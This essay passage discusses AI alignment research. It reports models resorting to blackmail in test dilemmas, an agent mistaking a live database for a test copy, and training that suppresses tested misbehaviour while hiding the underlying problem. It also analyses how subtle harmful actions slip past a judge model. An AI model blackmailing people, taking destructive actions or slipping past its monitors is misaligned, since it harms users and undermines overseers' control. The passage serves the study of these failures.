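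Mowshowitz considers the document solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. That principle is one of the more important ones for preventing naive mistakes, since most of the damage in the earlier cases was a side effect of a reasonable task.

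Training in judgement also works better in some situations than in others. Kutasov and colleagues suppressed bad behaviour on their fictional dilemmas by training a model on very similar ones, but it did no better on separate automated audits. The training had removed the behaviour that the test measured and left much of the underlying problem, which they warn makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

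Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice produced better results. In the test, by contrast, the model itself faces the dilemma and can act. The advice conversations matched the improvement from the larger set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did best on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the test dilemmas instead of about 1%.

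The experiments are encouraging evidence that good judgement can carry over to new situations, but they used older Claude models and mostly tested whether a model would knowingly do something unethical. A model that would never blackmail anyone can still mistake a live database for a test copy. Lindsey was also more pessimistic in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

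An agent with better judgement may still need an external judge, but the two together may let through more harmful actions than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose training cuts the harmful actions an agent attempts from 220 in 1,000 difficult situations to 10, and the judge misses 17% of harmful actions. If the judge is equally good at catching the remaining 10, fewer than two get through. But training may remove mainly the obvious mistakes, which the judge would have caught anyway. If the remaining 10 are all too subtle for the judge to catch, all 10 get through. This is more likely when the agent and the judge are the same model, as in Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, because the judge may misunderstand a request in the same way the agent did.
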